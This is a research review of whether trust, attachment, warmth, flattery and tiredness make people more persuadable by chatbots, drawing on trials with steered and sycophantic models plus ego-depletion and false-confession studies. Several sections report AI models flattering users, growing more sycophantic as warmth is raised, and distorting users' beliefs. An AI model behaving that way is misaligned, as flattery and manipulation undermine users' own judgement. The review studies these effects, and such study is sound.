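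Trust is the expectation that a source is competent and honest, while attachment is an emotional bond. People can trust a calculator without feeling attached to it, or be fond of a friend whose advice they ignore. Trust could make people easier to persuade because claims from a trusted source seem more likely to be true. Attachment could do so through what Kelman called identification, in which people accept influence to maintain a relationship with its source.

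Even if trust and attachment grow with use and make people easier to influence, the combined effect could be small, because the two effects multiply. If a month of use raised trust by 0.2 SD, and each extra SD of trust made a message move opinion by another 0.1 SD, the month of use would add only 0.02 SD to the message's effect.

### A dial for warmth

The most detailed evidence on attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional subjects or UK policy, with a model that either remembered earlier conversations or didn't.

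They also randomly varied how friendly and bond-seeking the model's replies were. To do this, they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that can be added to the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. Adding the vector made such replies more likely, and subtracting it made them less likely. At settings towards +1, the model joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Written instructions can also make a model warmer, but users can often undo them by asking it to act differently. In simulated conversations, such requests barely changed the steered model.

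The trial used Llama 3.1 70B, which is far less capable than today's chatbots. Its range of warmth is still relevant, because when Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the typical 2025 model was at about 0.3 on the warmth scale. Attachment in the trial peaked at 0.5. At the warmest setting, people liked the model less and became less attached to it.

### Less appealing, but harder to leave

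The appeal of the warm models faded over time, but people became sadder about stopping. In the first conversation, participants rated the warm models (those with positive settings) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (those with negative settings), on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because people tired of the warm models and grew to like the cold ones.

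Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between liking, the pleasure people get from something, and wanting, the drive to seek it out. They measured wanting mainly by how sad people felt each week that their conversations had finished. Sadness was about 6 points higher with the warm models, and it rose by about 2 points a week across all settings, slightly faster for the warm ones. About 23% of participants came to like their model less while becoming sadder about stopping. The researchers estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one.

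The rise in sadness came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. That weakens it as evidence of growing attachment, because the question had a different meaning by then. Participants might have been just as sad if their access had ended after the first week.

People became more reluctant to give up a warm model, even though they rated warm and cold models about equally helpful. This kind of attachment can therefore grow without a matching increase in trust.

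Participants' reliance on the model depended more on what they discussed than on how warm the model was. The researchers measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and whether they had acted on its advice or used information from it. After the first week, people who talked about emotional subjects scored 7 points higher than those who talked about policy. After the fourth week, they scored 10 points higher.

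### Beliefs about AI consciousness

At least one opinion shifted over the four weeks. At the end, users of warm models scored about 5 points higher out of 100 than users of cold models on the belief that AI systems really are conscious and have feelings. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session with the AI and answered the same questions a month later. The difference between warm and cold models was 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that changing what people believe about AI in general takes repeated interaction.

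That may be right, but the two studies also differed in timing. The four-week group answered at the end of its last session, while the single-session group had gone a month without contact, so an early effect could have faded. The researchers also did not randomly assign people between the studies.

Either way, the shift is an example of accumulated persuasion, not a sign of greater susceptibility.

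### Five days of relationship advice

People can start to feel closer to a chatbot within days. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version had summaries of the person's earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information.

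In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days went on, rated it more competent and useful, and said they were more likely to accept its advice. Closeness rose by 0.15 points a day and willingness to accept advice by 0.08.

This seems to conflict with the four-week trial, where people's sense of connection with the AI and of being understood by it fell by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale. But both findings could be right, because Kirk and colleagues first asked about this after five conversations, as many as participants in the shorter study had in total. People may warm to a chatbot over the first few days and cool towards it later.

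Ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness rose at about the same rate whether or not the chatbot had any information about the user. In the four-week trial, participants easily noticed whether their model remembered them, but memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found it.

After the first day, users of the two personalised chatbots were less willing to accept advice than users of the plain one. The version with memory had nothing to remember yet, so Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its instructions to personalise may explain the difference. Willingness then rose in every group, fastest among people whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile.

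Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure caused most of the changes. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence about personalisation, because they randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use. Everyone had five conversations, and no group spent the week without a chatbot. The topic also changed from day to day, and a conversation about setting boundaries with a particular person may lend itself to advice better than one about what makes a healthy relationship.

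On the last day, the researchers tested over-reliance by asking participants for unusual uses of a household object. The AI offered suggestions, some of them impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible uses. All three groups accepted about the same number of impossible suggestions. In an exploratory comparison, people whose chatbot had a memory accepted on average about 0.5 more plausible suggestions than the control group, but accepting a plausible suggestion isn't really a mistake. Since participants did the task only once, the results can't show whether five days of use had made them less critical.

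### Personal conversations, not just daily use

The topics people discuss with a chatbot seem to matter more than how many days they use it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a human.

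| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI: before | After | Would choose a human: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

People assigned non-personal topics also used ChatGPT daily for four weeks, and their preferences hardly changed, so daily use alone doesn't seem to be enough to change them. This is good evidence because the topics were assigned at random. However, the final sample included fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Many of the others skipped tasks or surveys, so those who remained were probably unusually diligent.

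A preference for AI can also develop quickly. In two shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues, people spent five minutes describing an emotional experience to either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a stranger. Some of the change in the 28-day trial may therefore have happened in the first few conversations.

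These preferences don't measure persuasion, but they could affect how much of it takes place. Someone who brings more personal problems to a chatbot gives it more opportunities to influence them, so its total influence could grow even if they became no easier to persuade.

### Flattery over repeated use

Three weeks with a flattering AI made people feel better understood but no readier to follow its advice. The main trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) assigned 1,364 American adults either to no AI or to twelve conversations about personal dilemmas with one of three versions of GPT-4o. One version supported whatever the user thought, one stayed neutral and one challenged the user's reasoning. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the person was considering or had done something unwise, such as neglecting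 sleep, so that agreement could do harm.

Of the things participants rated after each conversation, only the feeling that the AI understood them grew over the three weeks. It grew with both the flattering and the neutral AI, but faster with the flattering one, although neither had any memory of earlier conversations. Users of the flattering AI reported stronger intentions to act on their AI's advice than other users did, but those intentions did not grow.

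People felt more understood, but their intentions to follow the advice didn't rise. This is some evidence against the second link, that feeling understood makes people more open to influence. It isn't strong evidence, because stated intentions are a rough measure of influence and a flattering AI mostly endorses what people already want to do, so following its advice takes little persuasion.

Flattery did change whom people wanted to ask for advice. By the end of the trial, users of the flattering AI were nearly as inclined to ask it about personal matters as to ask close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than it was for users of the neutral AI. This difference between the groups appeared early and lasted for the rest of the trial. It was no larger among people who had trusted AI advice more beforehand.

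People may also choose to expose themselves to more flattery. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering AI. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, not that its advice was more useful.

### From trust to persuasion

The most direct test of the second link found only a weak connection, and it used a much simpler assistant than today's chatbots. In *Persuasion at First Sight?*, Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2024) invited people in the Netherlands to get a recipe from a virtual assistant every weekday for three weeks. On days 5, 10 and 15, the assistant also recommended a drink from a little-known brand, Belvoir, to go with the meal. The 242 people in the final sample then rated the assistant and the brand on seven-point scales.

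| Average rating | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the assistant | 4.76 | 4.74 | 4.81 |
| Attitude to the brand | 4.55 | 4.76 | 4.91 |
| Likelihood of considering the brand | 4.04 | 4.07 | 4.30 |

Trust in the assistant hardly changed, so this study did not show trust growing with use. People who used it more often did not come to trust it more either, but nearly everyone completed nearly every session, so the amount of use varied little between people.

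To test whether trust opens people to influence, Ischen and colleagues compared each person with their own average. People who trusted the assistant more than usual on day 10 tended to like the brand more than usual on day 15, a moderate association. This method rules out some other explanations, such as certain people giving everything high ratings. But the association was the only statistically significant result among four similar tests. Trust on day 5 did not predict attitudes toward the brand on day 10, and trust did not predict later willingness to buy the brand at either stage.

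Even the one positive result is correlational, because nobody randomly assigned people to trust the assistant more. Liking the brand on day 15 is unlikely to have caused the trust on day 10, but something else might have increased both. For example, someone who became keener on cooking in the second week might have rated both the assistant and the drink more highly.

Growing trust also cannot explain why the average attitude to the brand improved, because average trust stayed flat. Mere exposure to the brand's name is a more likely explanation. The researchers analysed only the recommended brand, Belvoir, although the questionnaire also covered two brands that the assistant never recommended. Comparing those two with Belvoir would have helped to separate the effect of the recommendations from the effect of answering the same questions three times.

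The assistant followed a script. Users picked a cuisine or a vegetable, and it gave them a matching recipe and occasionally a line about a drink. It wasn't built to argue for the drink or answer objections, which a current chatbot could do. The closest equivalent today is probably a sponsored suggestion inside an otherwise useful answer.

Few people think hard about choosing a soft drink, so under the elaboration likelihood model an effect of trust should be relatively easy to find there. The weak result gives little reason to expect a strong effect on firmly held political views. Trust might matter more for medical or financial advice, where people care about the answer but often can't judge it themselves.

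### Does a warmer AI persuade more?

Making an AI warmer does not seem to make it more persuasive. In an experiment reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), neither a chatbot's warm manner nor its tailoring to the user's context detectably changed what participants decided. Both affected how confident participants felt, but perhaps a shift of a few points in confidence is too small to change a choice between two options. This is only indirect evidence about attachment, since a warm tone is different from a bond developed over weeks.

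Jones and colleagues provide the best evidence that trust can increase persuasion. They found that an adviser persuaded more people once feedback had confirmed its good record. But that trust came from seeing the adviser proved right, not from familiarity. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the hints about universal basic income were not significantly more effective among people who already trusted the assistant.

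Attachment and influence occur together in everyday use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations for signs of disempowerment, which roughly means that an AI has distorted a user's beliefs or led them to act against their own values. Among conversations with at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, signs that it had actually occurred were more common when the user seemed attached to the AI or treated it as an authority. Attachment may have made these users easier to influence. But loneliness or distress could make people more prone to both attachment and influence, and someone who follows an AI's advice and is pleased with the result may become more attached.

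The Talk2AI data could support a better correlational test. Carrillo and colleagues measured trust every week, so researchers could check whether people felt more influenced in weeks when they trusted AI more than usual, this time with chatbots that can argue.

### Opinions in the four-week trial

The four-week trial also collected data on persuasion, but the published results do not include how far the conversations changed participants' opinions or donations. Kirk and colleagues have reserved those analyses for a separate paper. About half of the participants discussed UK policy, choosing from 25 topics. The model argued for each policy, and participants rated their support for it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In weekly tasks, participants also discussed a moral dilemma with the AI and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity.

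These data could test the second link much better than the recipe study did, because the researchers randomly assigned the model's warmth. If attachment makes people easier to persuade, any persuasive advantage of the warm models over the cold ones should grow from week to week.

Making the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. Its average sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, over a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used. A warm model may therefore have given in more often when users disagreed with it, which could hide any persuasive benefit of attachment.

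## Are tired people easier to persuade?

Tiredness may make people worse at spotting a bad argument, but there is little good evidence that it makes them easier to persuade in general. Many of the experiments behind the idea tried to tire people with a few minutes of difficult work, and large replications later found that such work hardly affects self-control. The question matters for AI because a long session can tire its user, and people can talk to a chatbot late at night, when they are already tired.

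### Why resistance might take effort

To reject an argument, people have to notice its flaws, think of objections and hold on to their own view in the meantime. In 1998, the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that all self-control draws on one limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next, a state they called ego depletion. If arguing back needs self-control, people should be easier to persuade after a task that uses it up.

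*Resistance to persuasion as self-regulation* (Wheeler, Briñol and Hermann, 2007) tested this prediction. Some participants first did a task designed to use up their self-control, while others did an easier one. Everyone then read a message supporting a policy they opposed. People who had done the harder task resisted the message less, mainly when its arguments sounded reasonable but didn't hold up.

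A year later, the psychologist Burkley published four studies, whose abstract appears in the blog post *Is offering candy to dieters a great way to sell them a car?* (2011). In some of them, the tiring task was to avoid thinking about a white bear. Depleted people were again easier to persuade, but this time the effect was largest for strong arguments. Burkley also found that resisting a persuasive message left people with less self-control for a later task. If so, a long argument with an AI could leave a person less able to resist what it said next.

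The two sets of results disagree about which arguments benefit from tiredness, but both can be made to fit the theory. Tired people may miss flaws they would normally notice, which would help weak arguments. Alternatively, strong arguments may take the most effort to resist, so they would benefit most when people are tired. Because the theory can explain either result, each gives it only modest support.

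### Agreeing without acting

Some of the agreement researchers get from depleted people may be shallow. *When attitudes and habits don't correspond* (Itzchakov, Uziel and Wood, 2018) had 98 meat-eating students in Israel copy out a paragraph. Half copied one in English, their second language, typing with their weaker hand and leaving out every space and every letter "e". The others copied a Hebrew paragraph normally. All then watched a four-minute video in favour of a vegan diet.

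The students who had done the awkward typing (the depleted group) rated veganism at 6.36 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 5.51 for the others, a difference of 0.45 SD. In what seemed to be a separate study, the students then chose a restaurant for a chance to win a free meal. About half of each group picked a vegan one (48% of the depleted group and 52% of the others). Students' opinions about veganism also predicted their choice less well in the depleted group.

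Across three such studies, with 339 people in total, depletion made people agree more but did not make them more likely to change their behaviour. Itzchakov and colleagues think that tired people fall back on their habits, and the third study supports this. Another possibility, implied by the elaboration likelihood model, is that opinions formed without much thought are too weak to guide behaviour. In either case, a tired user who agrees with a chatbot in the evening may not do anything differently the next day.

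The first study can't show how much of the difference came from the video, because everyone watched it. The depleted students also rated the meat restaurants slightly higher (6.65 against 6.41), so they may just have been more generous with their ratings, though that gap could easily be due to chance. A group that did the typing but saw no video would have shown how much the video contributed.

### The trouble with ego depletion

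All these experiments rely on the assumption that a short, demanding task reduces self-control. This once seemed well supported. *The Past, Present, and Future of Ego Depletion* refers to about 600 supporting studies, and a 2010 meta-analysis estimated the effect at 0.62 SD. But journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones, so researchers began running large replications with the analysis fixed in advance.

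*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger et al., 2016) tested the effect in 23 laboratories and found almost none. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, another prominent supporter of the theory, objected that the replication had used a task with a short track record. Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory* doubted that the two would have complained about the task if the result had been positive, but welcomed their plan to run their own replication.

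Five years later, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) reported a test in 36 laboratories, using tasks proposed by experts on ego depletion. In 20 laboratories, participants crossed out every "e" on a page of text. They then did a second page, either by the same rule or by a harder one that depended on whether a vowel was nearby. Researchers then measured how long participants kept trying to trace geometric figures, two of which were impossible. In the other 16 laboratories, participants wrote about a recent trip, some without using the letters A and N, and then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

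The harder tasks had almost no effect on what people did next. Vohs and colleagues had expected an effect of around 0.30 standard deviations, but their data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was the effect they expected. The result is more convincing because the people who designed the test would have liked to find an effect.

A third project, *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), did find a small effect. It tired people with the Stroop task, in which they name the colour a word is printed in and ignore the word itself. If "red" is printed in blue, the correct answer is "blue".

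| Replication | Laboratories | People | Effect on self-control (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 (plausible range −0.07 to 0.15) |
| Vohs and colleagues | 36 | 3,531, of whom about 2,460 counted in the main analysis | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) |
| *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10, or 0.16 without people who may have answered at random |

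Other evidence is mixed too. Katie Garrison's team at Texas A&M University ran two fairly large preregistered studies and called them the strongest evidence yet for ego depletion, according to the British Psychological Society. *Development of a within subject repeated measures ego depletion paradigm* reports an average effect of 0.045 SD in tests that measured the same people repeatedly. An effect may well exist, but it is probably far smaller than the 0.62 SD estimated in the 2010 meta-analysis.

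### What is left of the persuasion findings

The replications by Hagger and Vohs measured performance on other tasks, not persuasion, so they don't directly contradict Wheeler or Burkley. But they make it much less likely that reduced self-control explains those earlier results. If a demanding task reduces self-control by about 0.06 SD, it is hard to see how that could raise agreement by 0.45 SD, as in the vegan experiment.

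Small samples make the problem worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD, researchers would need roughly 4,400 people in each group. An experiment with about 50 in each group would almost never detect it, and any statistically significant result would greatly exaggerate it. The published persuasion effects may therefore be partly due to chance or have another cause.

Frustration is one possible explanation. In the 36-laboratory test, participants rated on scales from 1 to 7 how the first task had made them feel. The harder version raised frustration from 2.04 to 3.81, but fatigue only from 2.89 to 3.29. People found the tasks more difficult and annoying than tiring, which is unsurprising given that the longest took 15 minutes. Itzchakov and colleagues combined difficulty, effort and tiredness into a single score, so we can't tell how tired their students were.

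This also means the replications are poor evidence about real exhaustion. Vohs and colleagues found signs that depletion had a larger effect on people who reported more fatigue. But participants rated their fatigue after the second task, so some may have felt tired because they had just struggled with it. Researchers of police interrogation have studied a much harsher kind of tiredness, the loss of a night's sleep.

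One experiment very similar to Wheeler's original test found no effect. Caldas, Iglesias and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion at Different Levels of Elaboration*, gave 128 volunteers at a Brazilian university a letter-crossing task modelled on Wheeler's. The volunteers then read an argument for a compulsory exam at the end of every degree. The weak version relied on a professor's personal opinions, while the strong version cited evidence, such as a 30% higher income for graduates of universities that already had such an exam.

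Strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones, but the harder letter-crossing task didn't detectably change how persuasive either kind was. This result isn't decisive, because only about a fifth of the volunteers had opposed the exam to begin with, and people who already like a proposal have little to resist. Caldas and colleagues also didn't check whether the task had tired anyone, and their sample was too small to reliably detect anything less than a medium-sized effect. They suggest that future experiments stop using ego depletion and instead give people a second task to do while they read.

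### Distraction and the quality of arguments

Researchers studied how distraction affects persuasion long before anyone proposed ego depletion. In 1976, Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock had students listen to an argument while doing a second task that took up varying amounts of their attention. Distraction made the students agree more with a weak argument, because they missed its flaws, and less with a strong one, because they missed its merits.

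This experiment is a better guide to what tiredness might do than the work on ego depletion, because it requires only that people think less about what they hear, not that they have a limited store of self-control. Tired people probably do think less about what they hear. But unlike distracted people, who can't think about the argument even if they want to, they may still make the effort when the subject matters to them.

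A simple formula, in the spirit of the elaboration likelihood model, shows what follows:

shift = e × q + (1 − e) × c

Here e is the weight a person gives to the argument itself, from 0 to 1. The argument alone would move them by q points, and cues alone, such as an expert manner, would move them by c points. Suppose tiredness lowers e from 0.8 to 0.4. Let q be 10 for a strong argument and −2 for a weak one, because a weak argument puts careful readers off. Let c be 4 for favourable cues and −4 for unfavourable ones.

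| Argument and cues | Shift when rested | Shift when tired |
|---|---|---|
| Strong argument, favourable cues | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Weak argument, favourable cues | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Strong argument, unfavourable cues | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| Weak argument, unfavourable cues | −2.4 | −3.2 |

Tiredness increases the shift only when the cues are more persuasive than the argument (c is greater than q). With favourable cues, the average shift across the strong and weak arguments is 4 points whether people are rested or tired. An experiment that mixed strong and weak arguments could therefore show no overall effect of tiredness, even though tiredness had changed the response to every argument. The numbers are invented, but the pattern depends little on them.

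Tired people become harder to persuade when the cues are unfavourable, whatever the quality of the argument. *Mindless resistance to persuasion* (Janssen and Fennis, 2017) found something similar in people with low self-control, who resisted more when the setting gave them a simple reason to, such as a disclaimer identifying an advertisement or signs that other people were unimpressed. This work belongs to the same tradition as the ego depletion studies and needs the same caution. Still, it shows that even the research linking tiredness to persuasion does not support the claim that tired people agree with anything.

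The formula also conflicts with Burkley's finding that depletion helped strong arguments most. In the formula, lowering e is always better for a weak argument than for a strong one with the same cues. Burkley's result would make sense if resisting a strong argument takes willpower as well as thought, since the formula leaves out willpower. The vegan video doesn't help to test this, because Itzchakov and colleagues deliberately gave their messages both strong arguments and strong cues.

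### Judges before a meal break

The best-known evidence that tiredness changes important decisions comes from parole hearings in Israel. In 2011, Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After a meal break, the rate returned to about 65%. The researchers suggested that judges who have made many decisions in a row fall back on the easiest one, leaving things as they are.

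Critics soon pointed out that the cases did not come up in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer tended to appear last before a break, and they are less likely to get parole however alert the judge is. Granting parole also takes longer than refusing it, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will end the session with mostly quick refusals. Andreas Glöckner simulated this in 2016 and found that it could produce a drop in favourable rulings without any tiredness. He concluded that the original analysis had overestimated the effect.

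Both objections are convincing, and the drop was suspiciously large. If hunger or tiredness cut favourable decisions from 65% to almost zero within a couple of hours, people would notice similar collapses in hospitals, schools and offices every day. Tiredness may still have a smaller effect, but these data can't isolate it.

Even if the original interpretation were right and the judges refused parole because they were tired, this would not show that tired people are easier to persuade. The prisoners were asking the judges to change something, and the judges refused. On this account, tiredness would favour the option that takes the least work. A reader who already has an opinion may therefore keep it, while an employee with an AI-written report and a deadline would probably approve the report. Attention also declines during long periods of monitoring, which is a further problem for people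 whose job is to check AI output all day.

### Tired people and chatbots

A chatbot's messages are hard to class as simply weak or strong. Participants in the study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues rated the unrestricted AI's arguments as stronger than those of the slower, briefer version, so tiredness might reduce its advantage. But a long, fluent answer full of figures can impress someone who doesn't evaluate them, since people who think little about a message often judge it by the number of arguments. Tiredness could therefore leave the total effect about the same while making people less sensitive to whether the figures support the conclusion.

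The clearest danger is that tired people will believe false claims. Participants in that study were already bad at recognising inaccurate claims, and tired readers are unlikely to do better. Tiredness might also strengthen the effect of repetition. Ye and colleagues found that repeating a statement had little effect on people who had judged whether it was true when they first read it, and tired people may be less likely to make that judgement.

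Sessions of about half an hour don't seem to tire people enough to make them easier to persuade overall. Fatigue should have led quiz takers in the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues to accept more of Claude's false advice towards the end. They accepted less, so any effect of fatigue must have been smaller than whatever was working against it. The experiment didn't test conversations that last several hours, or users who are already tired when they start, such as after a night shift.

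Neither Schoenegger and colleagues nor the Hackenburg teams randomly assigned people to be tired, so their results can't separate the effect of fatigue from other influences. Comparing users at midnight with users at noon wouldn't do this either, because the two groups differ in their jobs, their moods and what they ask about. Making conversations longer has a similar problem, because longer conversations also contain more claims. In the repeated tests in *Development of a within subject repeated measures ego depletion paradigm*, participants became more tired and more practised as the session went on, and both changes interfered with the effect the researchers were trying to measure.

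A better experiment would tire people with something unrelated to the AI. Researchers could randomly assign half the participants to two hours of demanding work and the other half to rest, then ask them all how tired they felt. An AI would then give each person either a sound or a flawed argument for the same conclusion. Tired participants should find both arguments more persuasive if tiredness lowers resistance in general, but only the flawed one if it mainly reduces thinking. Asking everyone again after a night's sleep would show whether the tired participants had changed their minds or had agreed only so that the conversation would end.

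## What do long police interrogations show about giving in?

Long police interrogations show that people under enough pressure will sometimes agree to something false and very damaging to them. They are weaker evidence that time alone wears people down, because a long interrogation usually also involves isolation, repeated accusations and lost sleep, and sometimes lies about the evidence. An ordinary conversation with a chatbot has few of these features, though someone who stays up all night alone with one is at least isolated and losing sleep.

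### Proven false confessions

The best-known figures come from the legal scholars Steven Drizin and Richard Leo, who in 2004 analysed 125 false confessions to American police between 1971 and 2002. They found the cases mainly by searching news and legal databases, and counted only confessions that other evidence had proved false. This meant that no crime had happened, the confessor had been in jail at the time, police had found the real culprit, or scientific evidence such as DNA had cleared the confessor.

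Drizin and Leo could establish the length of the interrogation in only 44 cases. The average was 16.3 hours and the median was 12. Seven interrogations lasted less than six hours, 32 lasted between 6 and 24 hours, and five lasted more than a day. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025), the latest scientific review of the subject, reports that ordinary interrogations are much shorter, with most lasting between about 30 minutes and two hours. In one survey, 631 North American investigators put the average at 1.6 hours.

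The interrogation times run from start to finish and include breaks, so a sixteen-hour interrogation involves less than sixteen hours of questioning. Drizin and Leo took some of the figures from newspaper reports they could not check, and they warn that lawyers sometimes count all of a suspect's time in custody as interrogation.

### Why the average doesn't give a risk per hour

We can't tell from these figures whether every extra hour makes a false confession more likely, because Drizin and Leo started with false confessions and looked back at how long the interrogations had lasted. To calculate the risk, we would also need to know how many innocent people the police questioned for just as long without getting a confession, and nobody collects that information.

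The missing number matters a great deal. In the 44 cases, 84% of the interrogations lasted at least six hours. If p is the share of all innocent suspects whose interrogations last that long, the risk of a false confession in a long interrogation, divided by the risk in a shorter one, is:

(0.84 / p) ÷ (0.16 / (1 − p))

| Share of innocent suspects questioned for six hours or more (p) | Risk in long interrogations compared with shorter ones |
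|---|---|
| 1% | About 520 times as high |
| 30% | About 12 times as high |
| 84% | The same |

Among all suspects, p is probably small. But 81% of the 125 confessions were to murder, and police are likely to question murder suspects for much longer than shoplifters. Comparing these cases with ordinary interrogations therefore exaggerates the effect of length.

Even the correct ratio would not show that longer interrogations cause false confessions. Police often stop questioning soon after a suspect confesses, so an interrogation's length partly measures how long the suspect held out. Someone who gives in after 14 hours may have been more resistant than someone who gives in after one. The suspects were also unusual, since about a third of those whose age was known were under 18.

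False confessions to minor crimes after brief questioning are also less likely to come to light, because few people would pay for a DNA test or write a newspaper article about such cases. Surveys suggest that false confessions are fairly common. According to *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* (2021), 13.8% of 2,726 pupils whom police had questioned in seven European countries said they had confessed falsely. Researchers can't verify such answers, and some people confess falsely without being pressured. Kassin and colleagues cite a survey of young detainees in which about half of those who reported a false confession said they had been protecting somebody else.

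### From accusation to confession

In 2012, Leo and the psychologist Deborah Davis argued that interrogation gradually weakens people's self-control until they can no longer resist the wish to make it stop. Police begin by isolating the suspect from friends and family, preferably in a small, bare room without windows, where nobody can offer support or a second opinion.

An officer then states, with complete confidence, that the suspect is guilty. Under the Reid technique, the most influential method in American police training, officers interrupt denials and reject alibis. They may also claim to have evidence that doesn't exist, which American law allows. The suspect learns that denying the crime only leads to more questions.

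Officers make the consequences of confessing seem less serious, for example by offering sympathy or suggesting that the crime was an accident. The suspect focuses on the relief that a confession promises in the next few minutes and gives less weight to a prison sentence years away. Innocent people may also expect the truth to come out later. Jeffrey Deskovic, who spent 16 years in prison for a rape and murder he did not commit, said afterwards that he had thought "it was all going to be O.K. in the end".

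The last part of the account is exhaustion. After many hours, suspects may be hungry and short of sleep, and Davis and Leo expected them to have used up much of their self-control resisting.

The evidence that people give in to get immediate relief is stronger than the evidence that they give in from exhaustion. *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* (Heemskerk, Smalarz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which students answered 20 questions about their past misconduct. In one group, every "no" led to 32 tedious follow-up questions, and students were led to believe that answering "yes" too often would mean meeting a police officer. A second group got the same follow-ups whatever they answered, and a third got none. The students then worked on word puzzles, unaware that these had no solution. The researchers treated giving up sooner as a sign of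 weakened self-control.

Across both experiments, the first group kept trying for 8.5 minutes on average, the second for 10.0 and the third for 10.9. In the full sample, only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant, so tedious questioning alone had no clear effect. To tire some students in the second experiment, they were given the puzzles before the interview instead, but they did not admit to significantly more misconduct.

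The students' giving up sooner is weak evidence that interrogation uses up self-control. That interpretation relies on the theory of ego depletion, which has done badly in large replications, and the students may just have been annoyed with the experimenter. Heemskerk and colleagues cite more informative earlier experiments, in which people changed their answers about past misconduct to avoid an immediate nuisance, even though this made a more serious consequence more likely later. They did so more when the questioning was prolonged. Longer questioning therefore seems to make people give in more easily when giving in brings relief. But people may simply want relief more as the questioning goes on, so the result doesn't show that their self-control runs out.

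### Confessing without believing it

Psychologists distinguish compliant false confessions, in which people know they are innocent but confess to escape the pressure, from internalised ones, in which they come to believe they may be guilty. Kelman drew the same distinction between compliance and internalisation.

The Central Park case is an example of compliance. In 1989, after long interrogations, five teenagers confessed to taking part in an attack on a jogger in New York. Each said he had played a minor part and expected the police to let him go once he confessed. They withdrew their confessions immediately, but juries convicted them, and it took 13 years to clear their names.

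Peter Reilly's confession was internalised, meaning that he came to believe it. In 1973, when he was 18, he found his mother dying from a violent attack. After hours of questioning, police told him that he had failed a lie-detector test and that the test could not be wrong. He began to doubt himself and later said, "Well, it really looks like I did it." Eventually he described a vivid but false memory of cutting her throat. Such beliefs often fade after the interrogation, but Kassin and colleagues describe two people in Nebraska who still had "memories" of a murder 20 years later, after DNA had cleared them.

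Exhaustion alone can make a person comply, but to believe a false accusation they probably also need a reason to distrust their own memory. False evidence can supply that reason within minutes, so this kind of influence doesn't require long exposure. In a 1996 experiment by Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel, researchers accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key. None of them had pressed it, but 48% signed a confession even when no one claimed to have seen them do it. When another person falsely claimed to have seen it, 94% signed, and a substantial number came to believe they were responsible.

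### A night without sleep

*Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2016) used a similar accusation to test the effect of losing a night's sleep. The researchers repeatedly warned 88 students never to press the Escape key because it could destroy the study's data. About a week after their first visit, half the students slept for eight hours in the laboratory and the other half stayed awake all night. In the morning, the researchers showed each student a written account of their visits that falsely said they had pressed the key, and asked them to type their name to confirm it was accurate. Those who refused were asked once more.

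| | Slept | Stayed awake |
|---|---|---|
| Signed at the first request | 8 of 44 (18%) | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| Signed at the second, among those who had refused | 9 of 36 (25%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Signed in total | 17 of 44 (39%) | 30 of 44 (68%) |

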